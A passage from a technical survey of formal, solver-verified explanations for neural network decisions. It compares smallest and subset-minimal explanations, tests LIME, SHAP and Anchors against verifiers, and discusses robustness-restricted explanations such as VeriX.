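| glass (9) | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| australian (14) | 8.79 | unfinished | 0.33 | unfinished |
| auto (25) | 19.99 | unfinished | 0.36 | unfinished |
| backache (32) | 19.28 | unfinished | 0.85 | unfinished |

Searching for the smallest explanations was most worthwhile on the voting records, where they were about a quarter shorter than the minimal ones and took twice as long to compute. On hepatitis, they were two features shorter and took 48 times as long. Across the nine datasets where the computation finished, they were 0.8 of a feature shorter on average. In each of these datasets, the longest explanation was the same length with either algorithm. In seven of the nine, some sample needed every feature, so it had only one explanation and no shorter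 one could be found.

Ignatiev and colleagues report that subset-minimal explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, and smallest explanations 52.6%. The first figure covers all twelve datasets, but the second covers only the nine on which the computation finished. On those nine, subset-minimal explanations averaged about 58%, so the difference is closer to 6 percentage points than 8.

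The three unfinished datasets are limited evidence of difficulty, because the limit of 1,800 seconds per dataset allowed only 2.6 to 11 seconds for each of its 164 to 691 samples. The runs may have needed slightly more time or much more. The evidence from images is clearer, since neither the MILP solver nor any of the SMT solvers found a single smallest explanation on the MNIST digits within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations "seems questionable".

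### Bounding the distance to the smallest

Bassan and Katz (TACAS 2023) asked how much larger their explanation could be than the smallest one, instead of trying to find the smallest. Their program runs two threads in parallel. One is the one-pass procedure, which tries to free features in order of increasing importance according to LIME. The number of features not yet freed is an upper bound on the size of the smallest explanation, and it falls as the thread frees more features.

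The other thread produces a lower bound from the smallest contrastive sets. It first frees each feature in turn, with all the others fixed. If the verifier returns SAT, that feature alone can alter the decision, and Bassan and Katz call it a contrastive singleton. Every explanation must contain all the singletons, because it must include at least one feature from each contrastive set. These queries tend to be fast because only one feature can vary.

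The thread then does the same for pairs of the remaining features. Every explanation has to contain at least one feature from each contrastive pair. If we draw the features as points and join the two members of each pair with a line, the fewest features that touch every line form what graph theory calls a minimum vertex cover. The pairs contain no singletons, so the two counts never overlap and Bassan and Katz can add them:

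number of singletons + size of the minimum vertex cover ≤ size of the smallest explanation

Dividing the upper bound by the lower bound then gives the maximum ratio between the size of the explanation found and the size of the smallest one. For example, if the explanation found has 7 features and the lower bound is 5, it is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

The loan network has no singletons, because y stays at 0.5 or more when only one feature varies. Its contrastive pairs are {1,3} and {2,3}, and feature 3 covers both, so the lower bound on explanation size is 1. If the first thread found {1,2}, the ratio is 2/1 = 2, and {1,2} is in fact twice the size of the smallest explanation. If it found {3}, the ratio is 1, so {3} is provably a smallest explanation, and no hitting-set search is needed.

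Computing a minimum vertex cover can take a long time on a large graph, so Bassan and Katz used a standard greedy algorithm. It picks a line that the cover does not touch yet, adds both end points to the cover, and repeats until no such line is left. The resulting cover can be up to twice the minimum size, so its size is not a safe lower bound. In the loan network, the algorithm might pick the pair {1,3} and add both features, which also covers {2,3}. Using the cover's size of 2 as a lower bound would then wrongly certify {1,2} as a smallest explanation. The lines that the algorithm picked form a matching, meaning that no two of them share an end point, so every explanation needs a separate feature for each. The number of picked lines, here 1, is therefore a safe lower bound.

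After an hour, the average ratio was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size. (An appendix table gives 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST.) A ratio of 1.61 means, for example, an explanation of 322 pixels and a lower bound of 200. The networks had two hidden layers with 30 and 10 neurons, so they were deeper than those of 2019 but still tiny. Only 16% of the MNIST runs finished within the hour, but the ratio is still valid because an unfinished run has a sufficient set and a partial lower bound.

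The reported ratios are too low, by a factor of at most 2, if Bassan and Katz added the greedy covers at full size, as their formula does with the vertex cover. The error is probably smaller than that on MNIST, where the lower bound rose steeply while the program was finding singletons and slowly once it moved on to pairs.

The choice of images matters more. Bassan and Katz explained the 100 images from each collection on which the network was least confident, and the lower bound works best on such inputs. When a network is confident, changing one or two features more often fails to alter its decision, and the method then finds no singletons or pairs. Consider a classifier that answers "yes" when at least three of five yes-or-no features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), changing any of the three 1s alters the decision, so there are three singletons and the lower bound of 3 is exact.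 For (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the smallest explanation also has three features, but no change to one or two features alters the decision, so the lower bound is 0.

Larger contrastive sets would help with such inputs, and Bassan and Katz describe how to include them. As the sets grow, the computation increases quickly, since an image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples, and the greedy approximation gets worse. Bassan and Katz focus more on reducing the number of queries and on explanations built from groups of pixels, called bundles.

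### Whether the smallest explanation is worth its price

Barceló and colleagues argue that the fewer features an explanation has, the more information it provides about the decision. On the voting records, each vote left out doubles the number of records the guarantee covers, so leaving out 1.1 more votes roughly doubles its coverage, which is worth the extra 0.12 seconds.

Smallest explanations also make it fairer to compare networks. The subset-minimal explanations of the four networks' decisions on one Republican's voting record contained 3 to 5 votes, but some of that difference may come from the order in which the program tried the votes. Any difference in length between smallest explanations would come from the networks.

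Still, an input can have more than one smallest explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 if at least one is positive. For the input (3, 2), either number is sufficient by itself, and the algorithm returns one of them arbitrarily. Size is also a crude measure of usefulness. In the loan network, {3} is shorter than {1,2}, but if feature 3 records the branch office, many applicants would learn more from the longer explanation. For images, the reduction may not matter to a reader, because the 500-pixel explanations of 2019 would still have more than 300 pixels if they became a third shorter.

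For a small network on tabular data, it seems sensible to run the one-pass procedure several times with different orders and keep the shortest result. On hepatitis, 48 such runs take about as long as one search for the smallest explanation. The runs are not guaranteed to find it, but Bassan and Katz's lower bound can sometimes prove that one has. With 19 features, checking every single feature and pair for this bound takes at most 190 queries, or about 0.6 seconds if each takes as long as an average query in the one-pass procedure. If the bound equals the length of the shortest explanation found, no smaller one exists. Otherwise, the hitting-set algorithm could shorten the explanation by at most the difference, and the user can decide whether to run it.

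## Checking heuristic explanations with a solver, 2019–2025

Finding a subset-minimal explanation takes one query per feature, but checking a set proposed by another method takes only one. In 2019, researchers began running this check on the output of popular heuristic tools, and on most datasets the majority of the explanations failed.

### What LIME, SHAP and Anchors compute

All three tools run the model on many inputs without looking inside it. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients become the features' scores, and the user decides how many features to show. The linear model is meant to behave like the real one near this input. SHAP scores divide the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output among the features. Neither LIME nor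 SHAP is meant to guarantee that the highest-scoring features are enough to determine the decision.

Anchors comes closer to such a claim. It returns a rule that the input satisfies, such as "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, draws inputs that satisfy the rule from a chosen distribution and defines the rule's precision as the expected share of them that get the same decision as the original input. Anchors estimates this precision by sampling. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the goal is to find the rule with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the most inputs, among those whose precision reaches a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

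Suppose the features in the loan network vary independently and uniformly, and consider the rule "x1 = 1" for the applicant (1, 1, 1). With x1 = 1, the output is y = x2 + x3 − 0.5, so the network refuses only if x2 + x3 is at most 0.5. This happens for one applicant in eight, so the rule's precision is 87.5%. Anchors would accept the rule with a threshold of 0.8 and reject it with the default of 0.95.

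A sufficient explanation allows no exceptions. Marques-Silva objects that a heuristic explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application, which he thinks makes it useless in practice. The rule "x1 = 1" has this problem, since it also fits the applicant (1, 0, 0), whom the network declines.

### Testing, refining and repairing a set

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a procedure that checks a heuristic explanation and, if it is sufficient, removes unnecessary features. The solver fixes the features that the heuristic named and searches for an input with a different decision. If it finds one (SAT), the explanation is insufficient, or "optimistic" in the paper's terms, and the input is a counterexample. If none exists (UNSAT), the program runs the one-pass procedure on the named features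 alone. The explanation was "pessimistic" if this removes any feature, and already subset-minimal otherwise.

The program can also repair an insufficient explanation. It fixes all the features and runs the one-pass procedure, trying the heuristic's features last. Features tried later are more likely to stay, so the result tends to resemble the original explanation, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose we repair {1} for the loan applicant (1, 1, 1) by trying the features in the order 2, 3, 1. Freeing feature 2 leaves {1,3}, which is sufficient. Feature 3 has to stay because {1} is not sufficient. Freeing feature 1 then leaves {3}, which is sufficient but shares no feature with the original explanation. The order 3, 2, 1 would have given {1,2}. Ignatiev and colleagues accepted the lack of a guarantee because finding the closest sufficient set is probably much harder, in some settings as hard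 as finding a smallest explanation.

A toy model that sorts animals into seven classes illustrates the procedure. To explain why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile, Anchors gave four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad also has these features, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired explanation has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model gives each class a score based on a single feature, and each of these six features keeps down the score of one rival class. The toad has no tail, which raises its amphibian score from −0.0547 to 0.0079, above the reptile score of −0.0445 that the model gives to animals without venom.

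### Results on boosted trees

The main experiment used boosted trees. A boosted-tree model adds up the scores of many small decision trees, here 50 per class with a depth of 3, and chooses the class with the highest total. Ignatiev and colleagues found these models much easier for an SMT solver than the neural networks they had explained before. They computed a LIME and an Anchors explanation for every distinct sample in five tabular datasets, two about loans or credit, two about reoffending and one about income.

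| Dataset (samples) | LIME, insufficient | Anchors, insufficient | LIME, reducible | Anchors, reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, income (5,579) | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| lending (4,414) | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| recidivism (3,696) | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| compas, reoffending (778) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| german, credit (1,000) | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

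The remaining explanations were subset-minimal. Anchors did well only on the lending data, where subset-minimal explanations averaged 1.4 features, so a rule had few features to miss. On the german data, the smallest explanations that the solver found averaged 6.3 of the 21 features and never had fewer than 3, while the average Anchors rule had 2.2, so most of those rules were too short to be sufficient.

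Ignatiev and colleagues were surprised that Anchors did not clearly beat LIME, but the comparison favoured LIME. LIME takes the number of features to return as an input, and they set it to the size of a subset-minimal explanation that the solver had already found for the same sample, whereas Anchors determines its own explanation length. Even with this advantage, LIME's explanations were insufficient for most samples in four of the five datasets.

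On four of the datasets, the check took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average, less than Anchors needed to produce the rule, and a repair took at most 0.41 seconds. On the german data, the check took 1.33 seconds and a repair 8.26 seconds. So for small boosted trees, there is little reason to show someone a heuristic explanation without checking it.

### Counting the exceptions

A single counterexample proves that a rule has exceptions, but not that they are common. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, also from 2019, estimated how common they are. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so that a formula of true-or-false statements can describe the whole network. A program called a model counter then estimates how many inputs satisfy the formula, and the rule's precision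 is

(inputs that fit the rule and get the same decision) / (inputs that fit the rule).

Narodytska and colleagues computed Anchors rules for 300 random inputs from each of the adult, lending and recidivism datasets, with a precision threshold of 0.95. The networks had three hidden blocks with about 25 neurons per layer. Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99, but the model counter's estimates differed from Anchors' by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for adult. On the adult data, a rule that Anchors rated as almost always correct would therefore fail for about a third of the inputs it covers.

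The counts are approximate, and each is guaranteed only to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, with a probability of 0.8. The error observed in earlier studies was about 4%, so the gaps are probably real, though not proven. The formula also weights every combination of feature values equally. If Anchors drew its samples from a distribution closer to the real data, a rule could have a precision of 0.99 on those samples and 0.65 on all combinations, and both figures would be correct.

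### Image classifiers in 2025

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, ran a similar check on ordinary neural networks for images. They compared Anchors and SIS, another method that looks for a nearly sufficient set of features without a verifier, with two methods that compute provably sufficient explanations. These were the one-pass procedure on the original network and their own method, which starts with a smaller version of the network. The table gives the share of explanations that were sufficient and the average time per image, over 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

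| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.56 s | 3%, 1.17 s | 17%, 0.14 s |
| SIS | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| One-pass procedure, original network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
| One-pass procedure, reduced networks | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

The networks were much larger than those of 2018. The MNIST network, for example, had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. But the guarantee was much narrower, because the free pixels could change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB, and by at most 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust. A set of pixels that fails under such small changes would also fail if the free pixels could take any value, so a test over all images would have been even harder for the heuristics to pass.

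The true shares of sufficient heuristic explanations could be somewhat higher than the table shows, unless every failure came with a real counterexample. The verifier, CORA, computes an enclosure of the network's possible outputs, which can be too wide to confirm a set that is in fact sufficient.

On the GTSRB traffic signs, Anchors took a seventh of a second, while the faster of the two verified methods took almost three hours. On MNIST, SIS took longer than either verified method and was usually wrong. A sensible compromise would be to run Anchors first and check its rule with one verifier query. Queries on nearly full-sized networks took about 0.25 seconds for MNIST and 16 seconds for GTSRB. If the rule passes, the user has a proof of sufficiency within seconds, although the rule may contain superfluous features.

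Bassan and colleagues also compared the explanations with the traffic-sign dataset's annotations, which mark where the sign is in each image. In their explanations, 93% of the features were inside the marked area, compared with 60% for Anchors. They take this to mean that their explanations are more focused on the sign. This is weaker evidence of a good explanation than the sufficiency results, because if a network relied on the background, a good explanation of its decisions would have to include it.

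### Whether the test is too strict

Ignatiev and colleagues say it is "not surprising" that most heuristic explanations fail over the complete input space, since the heuristics explore only inputs near the original. An Anchors rule with a true precision of 96% can meet its precision target and still fail the solver's test, because the prediction changes on the other 4% of inputs the rule covers. The counterexample may also be an input that would never occur in practice. Marques-Silva accepts that not all inputs are realistic and points to later work that excludes impossible ones.

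The objection explains some of the failures, but probably not all of them. Narodytska and colleagues repeated their count using only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. The average gap fell from 0.34 to 0.2 on the adult data, but only from 0.25 to 0.21 on recidivism and from 0.13 to 0.08 on lending. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) describes a test that used no solver and drew its inputs from a model of the data, so likely images counted more than unlikely ones. On images of the digits 3 and 5, the Anchors explanations kept the decision much less often than the target of 95%.

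The 2025 experiment shifted pixels by only 0.01, which leaves an image looking the same to a person, so the changed images are hard to dismiss as unrealistic. But the verifier searches for the worst pattern of shifts, which random noise might almost never produce. Someone who wants to predict the network's decisions on ordinary images could reasonably accept a rule with rare exceptions. A proof matters more when an attacker might look for the exceptions, or when a single failure would cause serious harm.

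### Whether Shapley values mislead

In a series of 2023 reports, Huang and Marques-Silva criticized SHAP on grounds that apply even when its scores are exact rather than estimated by sampling. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. One of the reports, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, constructs classifiers for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute score than a relevant one. Another, *Explainability is NOT a Game*, contains a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest absolute score.

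The loan network also approves the applicant (1, 1, 0), with y = 0.5. Features 1 and 2 together are sufficient, as they were for (1, 1, 1), but here they are the only subset-minimal explanation. Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant, and the network would approve this applicant whatever the value of x3. The exact SHAP scores for y are 5/12 each for features 1 and 2 and −1/2 for feature 3, so the irrelevant feature ranks first by magnitude. If we compute the scores for the yes-or-no decision instead of y, feature 3 falls just behind, with −0.30 against 0.33 for each of the others.

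Averaging causes the opposite error in Marques-Silva's regression tree, where feature 1, the only one that matters, gets a score of 0. Fixing feature 1 first lowers the expected output from 13/16 to 1/2. If feature 3 is fixed first, the expected output drops to 1/4, and fixing feature 1 then raises it. Averaged over all orders, these rises and falls cancel out.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that attribution and feature selection measure different things, so a disagreement between them shows no fault in either. They answer that they cannot imagine a meaning for Shapley values that would not mislead human decision-makers when a feature of "paramount importance" gets a score of 0. They add that the people who introduced Shapley values into the field made much stronger claims for them, for example that two feature values with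 the same influence on a prediction get contributions of equal size.

The reply seems right for the loan network. A score of −1/2 for feature 3 means that x3 = 0 puts this applicant's y half a point below what an average x3 would give. If the lender also uses y to set the interest rate, that difference is worth knowing, and the explanation {1,2} leaves it out. The criticism does apply to a reader who takes the score as a measure of what decided the approval.

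Marques-Silva describes recent proposals to compute importance scores from sufficient explanations. One way is to give each set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not, then average each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, as SHAP does. The scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the applicant (1, 1, 0), and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for (1, 1, 1), so feature 3 ranks first when it is sufficient by itself and last when it is irrelevant. These scores reflect only the decision, so they would not explain the first applicant's high interest rate.

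## Guarantees limited to a ball around the input, 2021–2023

The 2019 explanations of digit images were long, at about 500 pixels, and slow to compute even for tiny networks. Both problems come from letting every free pixel take any shade of grey. From 2021, researchers tried a weaker guarantee that lets free features move only a small distance from their original values. The 2025 comparison with Anchors on images used the same restriction.

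### From explanations to robustness queries

The explanations were long because a counterexample could set hundreds of free pixels to any values, whether or not the result looked like a digit. Wide ranges also make each query slower, because they leave more neurons that could be either active or inactive. Suppose x1 and x2 in the loan network start at 1 and can fall no lower than 0.7. The input to h, x1 + x2 − 1, is then at least 0.4, so h is always active and the query is plain linear arithmetic. In a larger network, a small range fixes the state of many neurons in the same way.

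Verifiers were already good at a closely related question. A network is locally robust at an input v if every input within a distance ε of v gets the same decision. An input that breaks this is an adversarial example. A distance-restricted explanation combines this condition with the earlier definition of sufficiency. A set S of features is sufficient within distance ε if

for all x: (x_i = v_i for every i in S) and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ⟹ N(x) = c.

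If S is empty, this is local robustness. If S contains some features, it is the same query with those features fixed.

The norm ‖x − v‖ determines what counts as a small change. Most of this work uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. Each free feature can then change by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box, and its limits are simple linear constraints. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so ε limits their total. The l0 norm counts how many features change, regardless of by how much. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that an l0 ball whose radius is the number of features contains every input, so the original, unrestricted explanations are a special case of those limited to a ball.

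### How the answer depends on the radius

The loan network shows how much ε matters. The table gives the explanations of the approval of (1, 1, 1) under the maximum norm.

| Radius ε | Subset-minimal explanations | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | the empty set | none |
| 0.5 to just below 0.75 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} |
| 0.75 and above | {3}, {1,2} | {1,3}, {2,3} |

If all three features are free and ε is below 0.5, y is lowest when each feature drops by ε, which gives y = 1.5 − 3ε. This is above 0, so no feature has to be fixed. At ε = 0.5, the applicant (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gets y = 0 and is refused. Fixing feature 1 alone then gives a lowest value of 1.5 − 2ε, which stays above 0 until ε reaches 0.75, and the same holds for feature 2. Fixing feature 3 alone is sufficient at any radius. From ε = 0.75 on, the explanations are the same as the unrestricted ones.

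The table would be different with the l1 norm. The applicant's features then have to fall by 1.5 in total before the network refuses, and changes to features 1 and 3 alone can account for this fall. The explanations therefore change directly from the empty set to {3} and {1,2} at a radius of 1.5, and feature 1 is never sufficient by itself.

A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, but it may no longer be minimal. For example, {1,2} is subset-minimal at radius 0.75, but at 0.6 either feature is sufficient alone. A sufficient set may also fail at a larger radius. The set {1} is sufficient at 0.74 but not at 0.75, where (1, 0.25, 0.25) is a counterexample. Someone given {1} without its radius could easily conclude that x1 = 1 ensures approval, although the network refuses (1, 0, 0).

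Huang and Marques-Silva proved that duality still holds: the explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa, as long as both use the same norm and radius. In the middle row of the table, the only contrastive set is {1,2,3}, so the explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}. If the ball contains no adversarial example, there are no contrastive sets, and the only explanation is the empty set. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) describe this special case in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*.

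The number of explanations can fall as the radius grows, contrary to a remark by Huang and Marques-Silva. The loan network has one explanation, then three, then two. Their next proposition, that a contrastive set remains contrastive at every larger radius, does hold, though the set may stop being minimal.

### Words in an embedding space

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) applied a restriction of this kind to networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. An embedding first turns each word into a list of numbers, here five, and places words with similar effects on the sentiment close together. Each word therefore has five features, which an explanation fixes or frees together.

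Without the restriction to a ball, a free word could be any point in the embedding space, including points far from every real word. La Malfa and colleagues expected most explanations to contain the entire text in that case. Even a small ball can have this effect. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" contained every word.

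They defined a free word's neighbourhood as either a ball of radius ε around its embedding or the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its k nearest words. They used the box for most experiments because k was easier to interpret and the queries ran faster. The box suits text better, since its guarantee covers replacing any number of the free words at once with any of their k nearest words. But it also contains points that match no word, so the verifier may reject an explanation because of a text that nobody could write.

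Each word also has a cost, and the aim is to find a sufficient set with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, this set is a smallest explanation. If the decision about a film review should not depend on a director's name, the name can be given a higher cost than all other words combined. The lowest-cost explanation then includes the name only if every explanation must. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if no explanation can do without such a word. In one example with ten input words, every explanation had to include the name "Derrida". By monotonicity, a single query can test for this bias by fixing every word except the protected ones and checking whether the decision can change. The costs are useful when someone also wants to see the explanation.

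The program used the verifiers Marabou and Neurify with two search algorithms. The first, the hitting-set algorithm, often failed to finish until La Malfa and colleagues added a fast attack that looks for counterexamples changing only a few words. For the text "this one is baaaaad movie!", the algorithm ran out of time after two hours without the attack and took 79 seconds with it. The second algorithm decides for each word in turn whether to free it, and abandons a line of search that can no longer beat the best result so far. It took 0.8 seconds on the same text, but on another it took 931 seconds while the improved hitting-set algorithm took 159, so neither was reliably faster.

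The networks had up to six layers and 20,000 parameters, and took inputs of at most 100 words. With the ε-ball, the reported time for the second algorithm rose about 300-fold, from about 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 176 at 0.05 and 2,540 at 0.1. The spread in these times was almost as large as the times themselves. The typical explanation grew only from 5 words to 7.5.

La Malfa and colleagues also checked Anchors rules against boxes of 15 or 25 neighbours. The rules had an average precision of at least 0.97 on Anchors' own samples, but in each of the four tests at most 12.5% were sufficient, and for one network none were. The team's program can repair a rule by adding the fewest words that make it sufficient. Unlike the 2019 repair of heuristic explanations, this repair always keeps the original words, but some words in the result may be superfluous.

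### VeriX: pixels and counterfactuals

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022; published at NeurIPS 2023) extended the restriction to images. Its program, VeriX, uses the one-pass procedure with Marabou as the verifier, but free pixels can change by at most ε. It starts with the pixels whose change affects the network's confidence least.

Wu and colleagues call an explanation "optimal" when it is subset-minimal. Their definition also covers networks that output a number instead of a class. For these networks, the explanation guarantees that the output changes by at most a chosen amount δ.

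VeriX keeps a pixel in the explanation when Marabou finds a counterexample, and it saves that counterexample as a counterfactual, a nearby input that receives a different decision. This requires no extra computation. Each counterfactual changes exactly one of the pixels in the final explanation, the one being tested. The query fixes the pixels already kept and those not yet tried, and the tested pixel must change because earlier queries proved that changing the free pixels alone cannot alter the decision.

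In the loan network with ε = 0.75 and the order 3, 1, 2, the procedure frees feature 3 and then keeps feature 1 because of the counterexample (0.25, 1, 0.25). The applicant would learn that a fall of 0.75 in both x1 and x3 leads to a refusal. For images, the counterfactuals show which rival class each pixel helps to rule out. In an explanation of a handwritten 1, some pixels helped to rule out an 8, others a 5 or a 2. Many of these were black background pixels that would have formed part of another digit if they were white. But a verifier returns any counterexample it finds, so a counterfactual need not be the nearest one or resemble a real digit.

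For 5% changes to the pixels of MNIST digits, the average explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. For traffic signs from GTSRB, with changes of only 0.5%, it contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds. Wu and colleagues stress that their networks were more complex than the 2019 ones. The new networks had ten classes instead of two, and the traffic-sign network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. But judging by the published specifications, both had 20 ReLUs, no more than the largest networks of 2019.

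Computation time rose quickly with network size. The table shows the average seconds per explanation with Marabou at ε = 3%. TaxiNet is a set of runway images from a camera on an aircraft's wing, and the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line.

| Network | MNIST | TaxiNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 161 | 115 | 675 |
| two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 616 | 387 | 1,830 |
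| two convolutional layers, one layer of 20 neurons | 4,957 | 8,815 | 12,935 |

The convolutional network took the longest, more than three and a half hours per traffic sign. It has fewer ReLUs than the network above it, so the extra time probably comes from the many additional linear equations in each query. On networks with 50,960 and 106,416 ReLUs, Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier with DeepPoly, which computes bounds without splitting cases and is sometimes inconclusive. VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation in those cases, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be longer than necessary. These runs took 31 minutes and 2.4 hours, respectively.

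Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors. The Anchors explanations were longer, at 495 pixels for MNIST, and only 37 of 100 kept their decision when the researchers replaced the rest of the image with parts of 1,000 other images. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure comes from the proof for 5% changes, not from the replacement test. A 181-pixel VeriX explanation has no guarantee outside its ball and could easily fail the replacement test. VeriX explanations are shorter partly because they only have to preserve the decision inside the ball.

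### Any robustness tool will do

Huang and Marques-Silva found that a verifier needs to meet only modest requirements to compute such explanations. It must let the user fix some features, report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. If it reported false examples, the procedure would keep features unnecessarily, and if it missed real ones, the explanation might not be sufficient.

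If the tool times out on a query, the procedure can assume that an adversarial example exists and keep the feature. The resulting explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal, as with DeepPoly. Because of this reduction, progress in robustness verification is directly useful for explanations. The reduction applies to any classifier for which such a tool exists, not only to ReLU networks.

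Huang and Marques-Silva tested it with Marabou on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, 15 times as many as the largest networks of 2019, but only five input features, so an explanation takes five queries. They explained each network's decisions on three random inputs at radii of 0.05 and 0.1, and allowed 4,800 seconds per query. Some explanations took about two seconds, and the slowest took nearly five hours.

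In their detailed results, 63 of the 135 explanations were empty at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, 30 were empty, but 29 others involved at least one timeout, compared with 6 at the smaller radius. The smaller radius made the queries easier but left almost half of the decisions with an explanation that contained no features.

A smaller ball did not always give a shorter explanation. In seven cases, the explanation was longer at radius 0.05 than at 0.1. This can happen when the smaller radius lets the procedure free an early feature it would otherwise have kept, which then prevents it from freeing several later ones. In an eighth case, the explanation was empty at 0.1 but had two features at 0.05. These answers cannot both be correct, so the table probably contains an error.

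### For and against the restriction

The main argument for limiting guarantees to a ball is that they can then be computed for networks and inputs that were previously out of reach. Another is that unrestricted explanations must also hold for absurd inputs. Wu and colleagues consider allowing every possible input unnecessary and unrealistic. In their runway images, 5% changes might correspond to a difference in brightness caused by the weather, and a pilot would want the position estimate to withstand that. Huang and Marques-Silva add that the limit gives a precise meaning to "local explanation", a term that LIME users have to take on trust.

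VeriX shows only that small changes to the free pixels leave the decision unchanged, although it calls those pixels "irrelevant". Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a skin-disease classifier whose diagnosis depends on the patient's skin tone, and suggest that VeriX could reveal this by including skin tone in the explanation. That would require an ε large enough to turn one skin tone into another. With a 5% limit, all the images in the ball show a patient with nearly the same skin tone, so the explanation might leave out the pixels that reveal the bias.

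The explanation also stops being a rule that someone can apply to other cases, because within a ball {3} covers only applicants with x3 = 1 who are close to the original applicant in every other feature.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that any classifier with real-valued features and more than one possible answer has inputs where an arbitrarily small change alters the decision. Proving robustness at a sample of inputs therefore doesn't establish it elsewhere, and the paper concludes that efforts to prove local robustness are misguided. This seems too strong, since a proof about one input is still true of that input. But the paper defends using robustness tools to compute explanations, which make no claim beyond a single decision. The loan network refuses the applicant (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with y exactly 0. A slight rise in any feature leads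 to approval, so the only explanation is {1,2,3} at every radius, however small. The applicant (1, 1, 1) gets an empty explanation at any radius below 0.5.

Nobody has a principled way to choose ε. Wu and colleagues found that for one image of a 0, every pixel was free at 1%, while at 100% few could change. They coloured each pixel by the largest radius at which it was still free and let the user choose the radius. This shows more than one explanation does, but it requires a separate run for each radius. For a single explanation, it takes less computation to keep its features fixed and raise ε until the verifier finds a counterexample. For {1} in the loan network, this would give 0.75, and the applicant would know how far the guarantee extends.

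## Fewer and easier verifier calls, 2022–2024

The time to compute an explanation is the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query, and a method that lowers one can raise the other. The one-pass procedure always makes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit, but the queries get harder as the run goes on. Bassan and Katz point out that each freed feature enlarges the space the verifier has to search.

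Freeing features, like enlarging the ball, leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive. In the loan network, h is always active for the applicant (1, 1, 1) if only feature 1 is free, but not if feature 2 is free as well. The digit network that Bassan and Katz used has 40 hidden neurons, which gives 2^40, or about a trillion, combinations of states in the worst case. Early in a run, when most pixels are fixed, the bounds on each neuron rule out nearly all of these combinations, but they rule out fewer as more pixels are freed.

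Some measurements are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on MNIST digits, traversing the pixels either in random order or in an order based on the network's sensitivity to each pixel. Both orders made 784 queries per image. The sensitivity-based order freed 114 more pixels on average, and its runs took 175 seconds, compared with 157 for the random order. Bassan and Katz found a much larger gap in running time between two networks with the same layers. Explaining an image took 141 seconds on average for the clothing network and 3,264 seconds for the digit network, even though they stopped each run after an hour. They note that the clothing network was less accurate and tended to have larger explanations, so its queries left fewer pixels free.

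Wu and colleagues also tried to make each query easier by replacing Marabou with the incomplete verifier DeepPoly. On MNIST this cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, because pixels that DeepPoly cannot decide stay in the explanation. On traffic signs it saved no time and added 28 pixels. The other methods from these years keep a complete verifier and try to make fewer or better queries.

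### Choosing which features to free first

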